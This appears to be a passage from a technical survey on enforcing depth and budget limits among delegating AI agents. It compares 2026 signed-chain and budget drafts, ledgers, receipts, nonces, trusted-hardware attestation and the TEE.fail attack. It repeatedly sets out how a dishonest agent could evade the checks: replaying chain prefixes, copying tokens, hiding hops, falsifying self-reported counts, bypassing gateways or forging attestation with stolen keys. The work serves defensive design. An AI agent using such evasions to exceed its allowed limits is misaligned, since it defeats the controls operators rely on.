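The bound holds only if honest agents keep the task identifier when they make further calls. If C's request leads A to call B, A has to add to the chain it received from C. If A starts a new chain instead, the task gets a new identifier and B treats it as new work. The same happens if A starts a chain for a request that arrived without one, so C could remove the chain each time around the loop and A would supply a new one in its own name. A should start chains only for its own users, and answer requests that have no chain without calling other agents.

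A also has to decide which other parties it accepts as roots. It could accept only its partners, or organisations listed in a shared registry. Trujillo's draft describes similarly strict control for agents that start other agents. The parent's certificate must list the type of agent the parent wants to start, and a live registry must confirm that this type is still approved. If the registry is unreachable, the parent can't start the agent. Operators could apply the same two checks to calls between agents, but a registry failure would then stop all new work, and newcomers would have to register before doing any business.

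If A accepts C as a root because C has real users, C can start any number of chains. Each new chain is a new task, so remembering earlier tasks doesn't help, and A has to fall back on a quota for C as a root.

### The Agent Identity Protocol

Several authors proposed signed chains for AI agents in 2026. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) describes the Agent Identity Protocol, which has working code in Python and Rust. The protocol uses an ordinary signed token for a single call. For longer chains, it uses Biscuit, an existing token format that lets each holder add a signed block.

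The root signs the token's first block, which contains the root's identity, the permissions it grants, a spending ceiling, an expiry time and a maximum depth. An agent that delegates the task adds a block signed with its own key. This block names the delegating and receiving agents, includes a reason for the delegation, and may narrow the permissions but not widen them. The last agent can add a block that reports the result. The token travels in a header in MCP and in the task's metadata in A2A.

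The maximum depth is the number of delegation blocks that the root allows. The default is 3, so the operators in the scenario would have to raise it to 5. Each agent that receives the token counts the blocks and rejects the token if there are too many. But if C is the root, C chooses the maximum, so A should use its own limit of 5 whenever the root's maximum is higher.

In Prakash's evaluation, a token with five delegation blocks takes up about 2.2 KB in the Python version and 2.4 KB in the Rust version, and verifying it takes less than a millisecond in both. In a test with two agents using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, creating, extending and verifying the token took 2.35 milliseconds of an average total of 2.75 seconds, or 0.086%. Prakash ran this test only ten times, and the whole evaluation on one computer, so the figures leave out real network delays. Even so, the tokens' size and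 processing time are unlikely to be a reason for A to avoid signed chains.

The security evaluation consisted of 600 attack attempts, 100 for each of six attacks:

- using a tool that the token didn't permit
- delegating a second time when the maximum depth was 1
- presenting a token that had expired a minute earlier
- checking a token against the wrong key
- delegating without giving a reason
- changing a character in the token

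AIP rejected all 600. An ordinary signed token without delegation rules stopped four of the attacks but allowed the extra delegation and the missing reason.

The result is closer to six successful tests than 600, because a program that rejects an expired token once will normally reject the next 99 too. The tests are good evidence that the code enforces its basic rules, including the depth limit on a token that contains all its blocks. But the only replay used an expired token, and none of the six attacks covered a saved prefix that was still valid, a thousand branches from one block, hidden hops, or a new chain started by C.

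Prakash acknowledges that the token alone doesn't prevent replay before it expires, and that colluding agents can misuse the permissions they hold. The main protection is a short lifetime, which AIP recommends keeping under an hour. If a token lasts 30 minutes and each lap takes ten seconds, C can still complete 180 laps with one saved prefix. A and B would themselves need to add the memory of past tasks.

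### Four other proposals from 2026

*Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP)* (Dalugoda, 2026) has the issuer of the first token sign every hop with the same key, instead of having agents sign their own entries. Each signature covers all the earlier hops. The issuer may set a maximum number of hops, but the protocol sets no limit otherwise. The current version assumes that the issuer and the other agents belong to one trust domain, which makes it a poor fit for A, B and C. Dalugoda plans to let agents sign for themselves in a later version.

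Dalugoda acknowledges the replay problem, in which anyone can delete hops from the end of a chain, or present an earlier copy, and the result still passes every check. An agent can also decline to record a hop. The draft suggests that recipients could confirm the number of hops they saw, or that the issuer could set the maximum to the exact length it expects. Because the issuer signs every hop, it could also count the hops for each task and refuse to sign any beyond the maximum, although the draft doesn't require this.

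The protocol also allows the issuer to reset the count when a task reaches its maximum, by creating a new token with an empty chain and a link to the old one. An agent that checks only the new token would see a depth of 0, so A should follow the links and add up the hops, or require the user's approval for each new token.

**The OAuth draft** builds on a widely used system in which an authorization server issues tokens that give limited access to a service. In *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose that this server sign a record of each delegation. They recommend that the delegating agent sign it too, so that a compromised server can't invent delegations. The server may enforce a maximum depth, with a recommended default of 5.

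The signatures on these records don't cover the previous record. The receiver checks that the chain is continuous by comparing the agents' names and confirming that the times are in order. That check would miss the deletion described earlier, in which C cuts out a whole lap and leaves A→B and B→C, so the order of the records depends on the server's signature over the whole token. The server could also count delegations, because C needs a new token for each recorded one. But C could present its first-lap token again, and Liu and colleagues don't require the server to remember that C has already used it.

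The draft does restrict who can start a chain. A receiver must confirm that the chain goes back to a token from a trusted server, with evidence that a user agreed to it. C can't meet this condition just by creating a key, but it could register its own user account and consent through that. The draft was set to expire on 18 September 2026.

The Agent-Delegation header carries a chain of signed links, each bound to the one before it. *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026) has the receiver set the maximum depth and reject longer chains before examining their contents, so C can't raise the limit by acting as root. The immediate sender also signs the web request that carries the chain. The receiver must get the root's key from a source it already trusts, never from the message.

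In Hassan's draft, the receiver identifies a task by hashing the signature on the first link, and ignores any identifier that the sender supplies. Every chain that starts with the same first link has the same identifier, so replaying a prefix doesn't make the task look new. The draft uses this identifier to count actions that change data, but A could use it to count every request for the task. Two receivers that don't share their counts can each allow the full amount.

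Hassan acknowledges that an earlier link stays valid after an agent extends it, and leaves that problem to other mechanisms. The draft also requires the same refusal for every failed check, so that an attacker can't learn which part to fix. If a request has no chain, A can still tell the peer that one is required, but if the chain fails a check, A should refuse the request without saying what was wrong. The only known implementation is Hassan's own proof of concept, which has had no outside review.

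**CapiscIO's hop binding** is designed mainly for audits. In the specification (CapiscIO, 2025; revised February 2026), the caller signs a record of each request. The record contains a transaction identifier, the address being called and the credential the caller used, and it should expire after about five minutes. It may also include a hash of the previous record, but the receiver must not refuse a request because it can't check that hash. The record has no depth field. A can verify that C made the call but can't determine its depth before deciding whether to accept it.

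An auditor can later collect all the agents' records, put them in order and look for gaps, but only if the agents keep and share their logs. The specification also lets an agent that combines several requests leave out the previous record's hash if none of them was the main cause, and C could always claim that this exception applies. A stricter chain could include all the incoming entries in such cases and use the greatest depth among them.

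| Proposal | Who signs each hop | What connects it to earlier hops | Who sets the depth limit | Can C build on a saved prefix? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prakash's AIP | The delegating agent | Linked signatures | The root; default 3 | Yes, until the token expires |
| Dalugoda's HDP | The issuer | A signature over all earlier hops | The issuer, optionally | Only if the issuer signs the new hop |
| Liu and colleagues' OAuth draft | The authorization server, preferably with the agent | Names and times, inside a token from the server | The server, optionally; 5 recommended | Only if the server issues another token |
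| Hassan's header | The delegating agent | A signature tied to the previous link | Each receiver | Yes, but the task keeps its identifier |
| CapiscIO | The calling agent | An optional hash | Nobody | Yes, because the receiver doesn't need the earlier record |

None of the five proposals can reveal hops that colluding agents leave out. For operators without a common server, the best combination is probably AIP's signed blocks with two of Hassan's rules, the depth limit set by the receiver and the identifier computed from the root's signature. The operators would also have to agree on how many requests each agent accepts for one task.

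### Chains with gaps

Many peers probably won't be able to sign a chain for years. Prakash cites a 2025 scan in which the security company Knostic found no authentication on any of about 2,000 MCP servers. BGPsec has the same problem. Before a network sends an announcement to a neighbour that doesn't support the protocol, it removes the signatures, which ends the protection. According to the IETF specification, early users can expect to benefit only within groups of neighbouring networks that have all adopted BGPsec.

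If B is honest but can't sign, no valid entry can follow the one in which A names B. C then receives a request with a broken chain or none, and even an honest C can't prove its depth to A. A and B should therefore adopt the same format before A requires it from C. Until then, A can treat a request without a valid chain as already at depth 5, as it does when a plain counter is missing.

A should treat missing chains the same way as invalid ones. If A refused invalid chains but gave full service to requests with no chain, C would stop sending one. The IETF specification warns that receivers may treat unsigned announcements better than badly signed ones, so removing bad signatures can get an announcement better treatment.

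## Making claimed volume and remaining budget checkable

A signed hop chain records one path, so A can count its entries without knowing what happened elsewhere. But volume is the total across all branches of a task, and no single message passes through all of them. Suppose the root allows 100 calls for a trip and signs a token that says "100 calls left". The token reaches C, which gives a copy to each of three helpers. Each helper makes 100 calls, and all 300 pass every signature check.

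The signature proves who set the number and that nobody has changed it, but not how many copies of the token exist or how many calls their holders have already made. If all three helpers call A, A can count the calls made with that token and stop at 100. If they call three different companies, the total can reach 300 without any company receiving more than 100, and C can raise that total by involving more companies.

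### What signed budgets let a receiver verify

The spending ceiling in an AIP token can be copied in the same way. Prakash defines it as a limit for each token, not a running balance. An agent that delegates may lower the ceiling but not raise it. The receiver checks that the declared budget isn't negative, but doesn't track what the holder has spent. If C receives a token with a ceiling of 50 cents, it can give three helpers 50 cents each. All three delegations are valid because none exceeds the ceiling, but together the helpers can spend $1.50. An agent may record its actual cost in a closing block, but Prakash leaves adding up the costs and enforcing a total to the software that runs the agents.

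A draft from June 2026 makes a signed budget much harder to copy. McGraw (2026), in *The Budget HTTP Authentication Scheme and 427 Budget Required Status Code*, proposes a status code that a server returns when a caller hasn't shown that anyone authorised it to spend. If A used it, an exchange with C would go like this:

1. C sends a request, and A answers with code 427 and a fresh random number.
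2. C gets a signed attestation from its operator, which authorises spending on behalf of a person or company. The attestation contains A's random number, an expiry time and a hash of the address C is calling. It may also state an amount.
3. C repeats the request with the attestation.
4. A checks that it trusts the operator, that the signature is valid, that the attestation's lifetime is no more than 15 minutes, that it matches this request, and that nobody has used the random number before.

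C's helpers can't share an attestation, because A accepts each random number only once. The operator has to sign every request, so it could count them. But McGraw's draft doesn't require the operator to keep a running total, and A doesn't check for one. If an operator signs 300 one-dollar requests against a $100 budget, all 300 attestations are valid. If C is its own operator, it can sign any amount, so A has to choose operators as carefully as it chooses roots.

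The draft recommends sending the attestation in the message body because its quantum-resistant signatures take up several kilobytes. A2A already puts the task in the body, so operators would also have to agree on how to combine the two. As with signed HTTP requests, A should require a hash of the body. McGraw lists only one implementation, which belongs to McGraw's own company, and the June version of the draft expires on 12 December 2026.

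Muruaga's *Bounded Agents* keeps budgets in software outside the language model and includes a running total. A sub-agent inherits the amount its parent has already used, and its ceilings can't be higher than the parent's. If B has used 40 of its 100 units when it delegates to C, C starts with 40 already counted as used. In one test, an agent with a budget for two transfers attempted three, and the software blocked the attempt.

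Inheritance alone doesn't prevent double counting. If C and two other sub-agents all start at 40, each has 60 units left, and together they could use 180. To prevent this, the gateway that handles all their calls has to track their combined usage. This total covers only one session. Of the 24 attack variants Muruaga tried on the system, only the one that split the work across sessions succeeded. If C runs the gateway, the remaining budget is also self-reported.

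### Ledgers, exclusive credits and receipts

An online ledger holds the only valid balance for a task, and every receiver checks it before starting work. When C sends A a request, the ledger reserves the most calls the request could use and releases the unused ones once A reports the actual number, much as A does with its own quotas. Copying the token doesn't give C more calls, because all the copies draw on the same 100.

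Every receiver has to trust and use the ledger. The ledger should require the spender's signature for each charge, or a dishonest receiver could use up an honest agent's budget by reporting work it never did. Whoever runs the ledger learns which agents call one another, and some companies won't accept that.

Receivers also need to be able to reach the ledger. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, prove that in any design where receivers share the remaining units, a receiver that can't reach the ledger must refuse work or risk exceeding the budget. Suppose A and B both know that one call is left, and then lose contact with the ledger and with each other. To remain available, A must approve a request that only A receives, and B must approve one that only B receives. If both receive a request, neither can tell that the other has one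 too, so both approve and two calls are made when only one was left. Local copies of the balance can hide the mistake, because both may show the expected 0 once the connection returns.

**Exclusive credits** avoid the need for constant contact. The root splits the budget in advance so that each unit has only one holder. Database designers have long used this method, called escrow, to let disconnected computers draw on a shared stock. It works if each holder's software follows the rules, but C can copy a credit as easily as a token. To prevent C from spending the same credit twice, either C's machine would need trusted hardware that blocks the second use, or the root would have to decide in advance where each credit is valid.

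For example, the root could sign 100 numbered credits, 40 valid only at A, 30 only at B and 30 only at a car rental agent. Each receiver records the numbers it has seen and accepts each one only once. Even if C's helpers all hold copies of the same 40 credits for A, A admits at most 40 calls, and the three receivers together admit at most 100 without having to contact one another or the root.

However, exclusive credits may leave some of the budget unused. If the trip needs 50 calls to A, A refuses the last ten even though B and the car rental agent may have credits to spare. To move ten credits from B to A, the root first needs B's confirmation that it hasn't accepted them and never will. The root also has to know the receivers in advance, but agents often choose their partners during the task. Exclusive credits therefore work best for a small group of regular partners.

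Receipts can reveal afterward that agents exceeded a budget, but they don't prevent it. After each call, both sides sign a record with the task's identifier, a serial number and the amount of budget used. An auditor collects the records and adds them up. If C's helpers made 300 calls to honest receivers on a budget of 100, the receivers' records will show all 300 calls.

| What C and the receiver do | What the auditor can establish |
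|---|---|
| Both hand in the signed receipt | The cost they agreed on |
| Only one of them hands it in | The same cost, and that the other left it out |
| Both leave it out, or sign a false figure | Nothing about the real cost |
| C takes the answer and never signs | Only what the receiver claims |

Receipts don't protect against collusion, because two signatures show only that the two sides agree. If C and its helper D have the same owner, they can hide calls between them, or sign for work that never took place and bill the root for it. AIP has the same weakness. Prakash's closing blocks are self-reported by default, and the delegating agent may add a signature after checking the result. If C delegates to D, that second signature comes from C, which is colluding with D. A signature from an outside checker would be better evidence, but the checker would need some way to observe the work.

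A refusal to sign is harder to prevent, since one side always has to sign last. If C doesn't have to sign until it has A's answer, it can take the answer and never sign. A can require C to sign the request and its maximum price before work starts, which at least proves that C asked. For a larger job, A can deliver the work in parts and withhold each part until C has signed for the one before. With ten parts worth ten cents each, C can avoid signing for at most ten cents' worth of work.

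### Budgets when replies go missing

Even an honestly kept ledger can allow overspending. Zhu and Wang describe a coordinator that may make two payments and allots one to each of two workers. Worker 2 makes its payment. Worker 1 sends a payment request but gets no reply, so the coordinator assumes the payment failed and returns it to the budget. Worker 2 spends the refund, and then Worker 1's original payment goes through, making three payments against a limit of two. The table compares this with the result under Zhu and Wang's rule, which keeps uncertain payments charged to the budget.

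| Event | Units left with a refund | Payments made | Units left without a refund | Payments made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each worker gets one unit | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Worker 2 pays | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Worker 1 sends a payment request and gets no reply | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The coordinator's timeout expires | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Worker 2 tries to pay again | 0 | 2 | 0 (refused) | 1 |
| Worker 1's payment goes through late | 0 | **3** | 0 | **2** |

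When no reply arrives, the coordinator can't tell whether the payment failed or the reply is late, and a longer timeout doesn't solve this. C could exploit this by accepting a paid task and withholding its answer until A has spent the money elsewhere.

In Zhu and Wang's protocol, every unit is in exactly one of six states, so that

available + in transit + reserved + uncertain + spent + written off = issued.

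Before a worker sends a request, its local store reserves the most that the request could cost. The store then marks the amount as uncertain and signs a permit. A gateway through which all protected requests must pass checks the permit before it accepts the request. If the worker sends the same request again, the gateway returns the earlier result and doesn't make a second payment. An amount can stop being uncertain in three ways:

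- A signed receipt shows the actual cost. The store counts this as spent and makes the remainder available.
- A signed certificate proves that the gateway never accepted the request and never will. The store makes the whole amount available again.
- An administrator writes the amount off, and nobody can spend it again.

Before issuing the certificate, the gateway must block the old request in case it arrives late. Blocking alone does not justify a refund, because the gateway may have already accepted the request and still be working on it.

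The protocol also handles branches that rejoin. If two agents report the same 40 units to A, A must not count them as 80. A can combine two budgets only if they have no units in common.

#### What the protocol has to trust

Zhu and Wang's protocol is designed to withstand crashes, lost or repeated messages, and malicious agents. It relies on honest infrastructure around those agents:

- the issuer of the budget
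- the controller that divides it
- the stores that record each worker's share
- the gateway
- the authority that signs receipts and certificates
- the program that resolves uncertain cases

Zhu and Wang explicitly exclude dishonest infrastructure, so the protocol would suit a single company, or A and B if they agreed on a shared gateway. If C ran its own gateway and others accepted its certificates, C could make a call, certify that the call never happened, and get the unit back. The agents must also be unable to bypass the gateway. C probably has its own accounts with other companies, and the protocol doesn't count calls C makes through them.

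The full guarantee also requires a receiver that blocks outdated requests, recognises repeated ones and reports what happened to earlier ones. If a receiver issues only receipts, a lost receipt can leave part of the budget charged forever. If the only cost figures come from the agent itself, the accounts can balance without matching actual spending. If a receiver can charge more than the reserved amount, the sender cannot limit the actual cost through its own calculations. It would need the receiver to enforce a hard cap, or would have to buy the work in small parts.

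C can still waste any budget it legitimately holds. It can also start operations and never let them finish, which leaves the whole amount uncertain. Zhu and Wang recommend a cap on how much each sub-agent may reserve, rate limits, and human review of large amounts that stay uncertain for a long time.

#### Proofs and tests

Zhu and Wang prove, under nine assumptions, that no unit ever has two owners and that each operation settles at most once. They also prove that the actual charges plus the maximum cost of all uncertain operations never exceed the budget. The proofs concern an abstract model, so a real system gets these guarantees only if each of its steps corresponds to a step in the model.

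They also used a model checker on a small version with two units and two actors. It covered all 16,592 reachable states and found no violation. When they allowed refunds after a timeout, it found a violation within a few steps.

Their prototype had two programs with separate databases. In ten test cases, the researchers forced a program to stop nine times, including just before and just after it saved a change. An independent checker found no violations in these cases, and it detected the error when the researchers added timeout refunds. The prototype didn't transfer budgets between stores or combine them, and the tests used no real payment provider. The results are good evidence that the rule handles crashes and late replies, but no test included a store or gateway that lies.

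### Random values that only the event reveals

Some reports can be checked without trusting whoever makes them. In TCP, which carries much of the internet's traffic, the receiver acknowledges the data that has arrived, and the sender uses these acknowledgements to decide how fast to send. *TCP Congestion Control with a Misbehaving Receiver* (Savage, Cardwell and colleagues, 1999) showed that a receiver could make a standard sender transmit arbitrarily fast, for example by acknowledging data before it arrived, so that the network seemed to have room for more.

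In their slides on the paper, Savage and colleagues explain cheating by motive and opportunity. A web server can easily send too fast but has little reason to. Someone downloading a page has a motive to cheat because they want it sooner, but people had assumed they had no opportunity. C similarly has a motive to misreport its numbers, and A gives it the opportunity by acting on them.

The remedy was to attach a random number, or nonce, to each piece of data. The receiver has to return a running combination of all the nonces so far, which it can't compute for data that hasn't arrived. A receiver that misreports can then only slow its own download.

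The general method is to require each report to include a random value that only the reported event reveals. Suppose A pays C for 20 price lookups. If the hotels put a fresh code in each reply and A can verify the codes, C has to return 20 valid codes to get paid. This proves that C made at least 20 lookups, but C could have made 200 and left out the other codes. To enforce a volume limit, A needs evidence that C made no more lookups than it reported.

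#### The ECN nonce

A later design catches receivers that conceal an event. Explicit Congestion Notification (ECN) lets an overloaded router mark a packet instead of dropping it. The receiver is supposed to report the mark so that the sender slows down, but a selfish receiver can ignore it. Spring, Wetherall and Ely (2003), in *Robust Explicit Congestion Notification (ECN) Signaling with Nonces* (RFC 3540), proposed the following check:

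1. The sender puts a random bit, 0 or 1, in each packet.
2. If a router marks the packet, the mark overwrites the bit.
3. The receiver adds up the bits and reports whether the sum is odd or even.
4. If the receiver reports no marks, the sender compares this answer with its own.

A receiver that hides a mark has to guess a missing bit, so each lie has a 50% chance of being caught. The chance of getting away with *k* lies is (1/2)^*k*, or about one in a thousand for ten lies. The receiver can't avoid the check by never acknowledging the marked packet, because later sums also include the missing bit.

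This works because the router destroys the bit before the packet reaches the receiver. If A gave C 100 secret codes and asked for the unused ones back, C could keep a copy of each code it used and return it as unused. An honest gateway would have to hold the codes, erase one for each call, and give C only those that remained. If C had 20 unused calls, it could not claim 60, because it would have to guess the other 40 codes. But an operator with an honest gateway could have it sign the number of calls instead.

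The RFC Editor's *Moved to Historic* (2017) announced the ECN nonce's retirement that November. The IETF explained that the nonce worked as specified but had never come into wide use, and that new experiments needed one of the two header values that carried the random bit. The nonce worked only if both ends supported it. Spring and colleagues suggested that senders could slow down receivers that never returned a sum, but while few receivers supported the nonce, this would mostly have penalised honest computers with older software.

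An IETF draft proposed replacing the nonce with a test that used only ordinary TCP messages, so senders could check for cheating receivers without the receivers needing new software. A can also look for tests that don't require C's cooperation. For example, A could give C a different reference number for each of ten permitted bookings, and ask B and its other partners to report every number they receive. If the same number reaches two partners, A knows that someone has copied it. C can avoid this test by taking the copies to companies that don't report to A.

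## Using attestation to vouch for a peer's counting

Several of the volume checks depend on the gateway reporting accurate counts. If C runs the gateway, A has no evidence for those counts except C's own report. Remote attestation gives A signed evidence, usually rooted in hardware, of which software a remote machine is running. If A can confirm that C's requests pass through a program that A has approved, A can rely on that program's count without having to trust C.

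### Attester, verifier and relying party

The usual terms come from RFC 9334, an IETF document that describes how the parties fit together but doesn't define message formats. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, name three main roles. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself. The verifier checks this evidence and issues a result. The relying party uses the result to make a decision. In the scenario, C's gateway machine is the attester and A is the relying party. The verifier could be a company that A trusts, or A itself. (The attester in the anonymous credential scheme had a different job.)

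Dishonest software could give a false description of itself, so one part of the attester measures another, typically by hashing its code. Code in read-only memory measures the program that starts the machine, that program measures the operating system, and so on. Each layer is measured before it runs. Nothing measures the code in read-only memory, so the verifier usually trusts the manufacturer for that layer. The manufacturer puts a signing key in the hardware and issues a certificate for it.

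Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways to deliver the result. In the passport model, C gets a result from the verifier and shows it to every company it calls. In the background-check model, C sends its evidence to A, which forwards it to the verifier. The passport model suits an agent with many partners because the verifier checks the evidence only once, but A may rely on a result that is slightly out of date.

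### How C could prove its count

Suppose several operators agree on an open-source gateway program and publish its hash. C runs the program in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor designed to stop even the machine's owner from reading or changing what is inside.

1. The processor loads the gateway and computes a hash of its code.
2. The gateway creates a key pair inside the TEE, and the private key never leaves.
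3. The verifier sends a fresh random number. The processor signs a statement containing this number, the hash and the gateway's public key.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with the published one. It then signs a result that names the gateway's public key and expires after an hour.
5. C's agent hands the gateway a request for A. The gateway adds one to its count, then signs the new count together with A's name and a hash of the request.
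6. A checks the result, the gateway's signature and the hash, and applies its limit to the count.

The public key in step 3 ties the evidence to the counts. Without it, C could show evidence from a genuine gateway and sign false counts with a key from another machine.

Attestation is much more useful for counting C's total requests than for establishing the depth of any one of them, because the gateway can't match outgoing requests to the incoming tasks that led to them. The gateway can read the signed hop chain that arrives with B's request, but C's agent can reword B's task and label it as new. A stricter gateway could assign every outgoing request a depth one greater than that of C's deepest open task. C could get around this by closing B's task with a made-up answer before calling A. The rule would also overstate the depth of requests from C's own users.

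### A counter that cannot give two answers

C can also attack the stored count. A TEE loses its working memory when the machine restarts, so the gateway has to save the count on C's disk. Encryption stops C from editing the saved copy, but C can replace it with an older one. To guard against this, the gateway needs a hardware counter that can only increase.

*TrInc* (Levin, Douceur and colleagues, 2009) presents a device that does little more than count and sign. The trusted incrementer, or trinket, contains a signing key and one or more counters, and could plug into a USB port. To number a request, C gives the trinket a hash of the request and a new counter value. The trinket rejects the new value if it is lower than the current one. Otherwise it signs the old value, the new value and the hash, and sets the counter to the new value.

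Suppose C's counter is at 11, and C wants to tell both A and B that they are receiving its 12th request. The trinket signs "11 to 12" for the request to A. The counter is now at 12, so the trinket can only sign "12 to 13" or something higher for the request to B. C can skip numbers, which makes its total look larger, but it can't give two requests the same number.

C could still show A an old signature from a time when the total was low. To prevent this, A sends a random number and asks for the current value. The trinket signs the random number together with the old and new values, both set to 13. It signs the same value more than once only in this case, and the matching values show that it hasn't numbered another request. If B asks at the same moment, B also gets 13. Without such a device, A and B would have to compare C's answers to discover that it had told them different totals.

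The trinket needs very little memory, since twenty bits are enough to number a million requests. A device that numbers *n* requests must hold at least log₂ *n* bits, because with fewer it would return to an earlier state and could sign two requests with the same number.

However, A has to specify which counter it accepts, because if C can choose a counter for each request, it can always choose a low one. A trinket can create new counters that start at 0, although it never reuses an old counter's identity, and C can also buy several trinkets.

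Each signed statement also has to identify the latest item counted, or a peer can leave items out. Levin and colleagues give an example from BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users trade pieces of a file and can gain by hiding some of the pieces they hold. Mallory receives piece *a* from Alice and signs "one piece: *a*". Mallory then receives *b* from Bob and *c* from Charlie, and sends both the same statement, "two pieces: *b* and *c*". The trinket has signed each number only once, but the second statement omits *a*. Levin and colleagues prevent this by adding the last piece received to each statement. Bob and Charlie then need different statements, which raises the count to three. C's gateway should likewise sign the hash of the latest request along with the total, so that each receiver can check that its own request raised the count.

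### Requests that bypass the gateway

Attestation shows A what the measured program did, but not what requests C sends from another machine. The trinket has the same limit because it cannot observe the computer it is attached to and signs only what C gives it. In each row of the table, C makes 300 requests.

| How C sends them | What the gateway truthfully signs |
|---|---|
| All through one gateway | 300 |
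| 20 through the gateway, 280 from another machine | 20 |
| Half through each of two gateways | 150 at each |
| 20 itself, and 280 through D, which has no gateway | 20 |

To close this gap, receivers have to refuse requests that the gateway hasn't signed. Levin and colleagues use such a rule when they add trinkets to PeerReview, a system in which participants check one another's message logs. A participant processes a message only if a signature shows that the sender's trinket has logged it. An auditor can then ask for the current log number and demand every entry since the last audit, so C can't leave one out. PeerReview's auditors also rerun each participant's program to see whether it would have sent the same messages, which works only if the program always gives the same output for the same input. An auditor could rerun the gateway's counting in this way, but not the choices of a typical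 AI agent.

Receivers can enforce the rule through credentials. When C opens an account, A registers the gateway's public key as C's only credential. The private key exists only inside the TEE, so C's agent can authenticate to A only through the gateway. A should register one gateway for each organisation, or add up the counts if a large company needs several. C could still open a second account under another name, which is the Sybil problem.

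If A adopts this rule alone, it gains almost nothing, because it already counts the requests it receives. The attested total is useful to A only because it can include C's calls to other companies. Suppose C calls ten companies 30 times each. If only three of them require the gateway, C can keep the attested count at 90 while making 300 requests. The count reaches 300 only when all ten require it. Until then, each company that joins turns away customers without the hardware and gets only a partial total, so the rule is more likely to start among a group of regular partners than in the open market.

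### Physical attacks on trusted hardware

The gateway relies on a machine that C owns to protect it from C. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on the TEEs in Intel and AMD server processors (The Hacker News, 2025). The attack uses a device placed between the processor and its memory to record the traffic between them.

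Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built the device for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. An earlier estimate put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The processors encrypt their memory, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. The researchers recorded the encrypted entries of a table that the processor uses when it signs. They then worked out the secret key by watching which entries the processor read during a single signature.

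The researchers attacked a fully updated Intel machine that verifiers would have trusted. With its key, they could sign a report that any program they chose was running in a TEE. They also passed off an attestation from another computer's Nvidia graphics processor as their own. On AMD's newest server processors, they extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine. C could use a stolen Intel key to falsely attest that it runs the approved gateway while its own program writes whatever count C chooses.

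The weakness was still unfixed in 2026. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it can't change the memory encryption in current processors with an update. AMD rules out a fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), saying its technology was never meant to withstand physical attacks. Chuang and colleagues therefore expect such attacks to stay practical for the foreseeable future.

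RFC 9334 notes that someone who physically holds a device can attack it in additional ways, so a verifier may prefer to trust individual devices rather than everything a manufacturer makes. Some blockchain projects that rely on TEEs have since begun to check where a machine is, or to accept only listed processors in secure buildings. Similarly, A could accept C's gateway only if it runs in the data centre of a cloud company that A trusts. C would then need help from someone inside the building to attack it physically. But A would have to trust the cloud company as well as the chip maker, and it may be simpler for A and C to pay an independent company to run the gateway.

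### Bugs, revocation and dependence on vendors

Attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that the program is correct. If a bug makes the approved gateway count connections instead of requests, C can send 100 requests over one connection and present a validly signed count of 1.

When someone finds the bug, the verifier removes that version's hash from its approved list. Results it has already issued stay valid until they expire, so with a one-hour lifetime, C can exploit the bug for up to another hour. A five-minute lifetime shortens this, but each gateway must then contact the verifier 288 times a day instead of 24, and even a short outage at the verifier locks out honest peers. Those peers also need time to install the corrected version, and until they do, A can give them the smaller quota it gives to peers without a usable counter.

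A stolen hardware key is harder to revoke because evidence forged with it looks the same as real evidence, so the verifier has to learn from another source that a particular machine is compromised.

Hardware vendors also decide who can take part. They issue the keys, choose which attacks to defend against, and could in principle certify a false device. An honest newcomer on an ordinary rented server may have no suitable processor.

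### Zero-knowledge proofs of a count

C could prove its count with a zero-knowledge proof instead of hardware. It would log its requests and publish a short cryptographic commitment, which fixes the log's contents without revealing them. It would then prove to A that the committed log has, say, 57 entries and that each entry raised the count by one. A could check the proof without learning which companies C had called, and without trusting Intel, AMD or the verifier.

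The proof covers only the log. If C sent 300 requests and logged 57, it can give a valid proof of 57. C could also commit to two logs and show a different one to each peer, so the peers would need a shared public record of commitments or a device like the trinket.

An attested gateway has an advantage over a proof because it can hold a credential that C never sees, which forces C to send its requests to participating receivers through the gateway. A proof can't hide a credential from C, because C computes the proof and holds all the secrets that go into it. Receivers could instead refuse any request that C hasn't first added to the committed log, but as with gateways, this stops uncounted requests only to the receivers that take part.

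### What two 2026 drafts define

*Agent Transfer Protocol (AGTP)* (Hood, 2026) proposes a separate internet protocol for agents that could carry MCP and A2A messages. The June version has an optional field in responses for RFC 9334-style evidence. When C calls A, C could use this field to learn about A's machine, but A needs evidence about C before it accepts the request.

Every response also carries a record that links to the agent's previous record by a hash. A server without a signing key may send the record unsigned, but Hood requires anyone who needs proof to reject unsigned records. Even a signed chain wouldn't stop C from keeping two versions, since the hashes show only that each version is internally consistent.

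The two fields that would help most with limits are not ready. Hood reserves a delegation chain for a later version without defining its format. The June version also defers the budget header that earlier drafts specified, although it lists "calls" as a budget unit. For now, Hood recommends per-agent and per-owner rate limits, which A can apply without the new protocol. The draft reports no production implementations and expires on 30 December 2026.

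*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a common format for signed records of what an agent did. A record can contain messages, tool calls and their results, the agent's reasoning and the cost of each model response. The format has no field for depth or total requests, but an auditor could count the tool calls. The signature normally comes after the conversation ends or at set checkpoints, so A couldn't use the record to decide whether to admit a request. Records can also contain customers' private data, which C may have good reason to withhold.

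According to the draft, a valid signature shows who produced the record but not whether it is true, and an agent that controls its own recording "can omit or falsify entries". The format names the recording tool separately from the agent, so an attested gateway could keep the record on C's behalf, but it would miss anything C sent by another route. The draft was set to expire on 29 August 2026.

As of December 2026, no public deployment appears to attest how many requests an agent has sent. The nearest examples are systems that attest which software is running. Chuang and colleagues broke some of these, including dstack, a kit for running programs in Intel's TEEs. They took a language-model chat service built with dstack and ran it outside any TEE, and it still passed Nvidia's attestation check.

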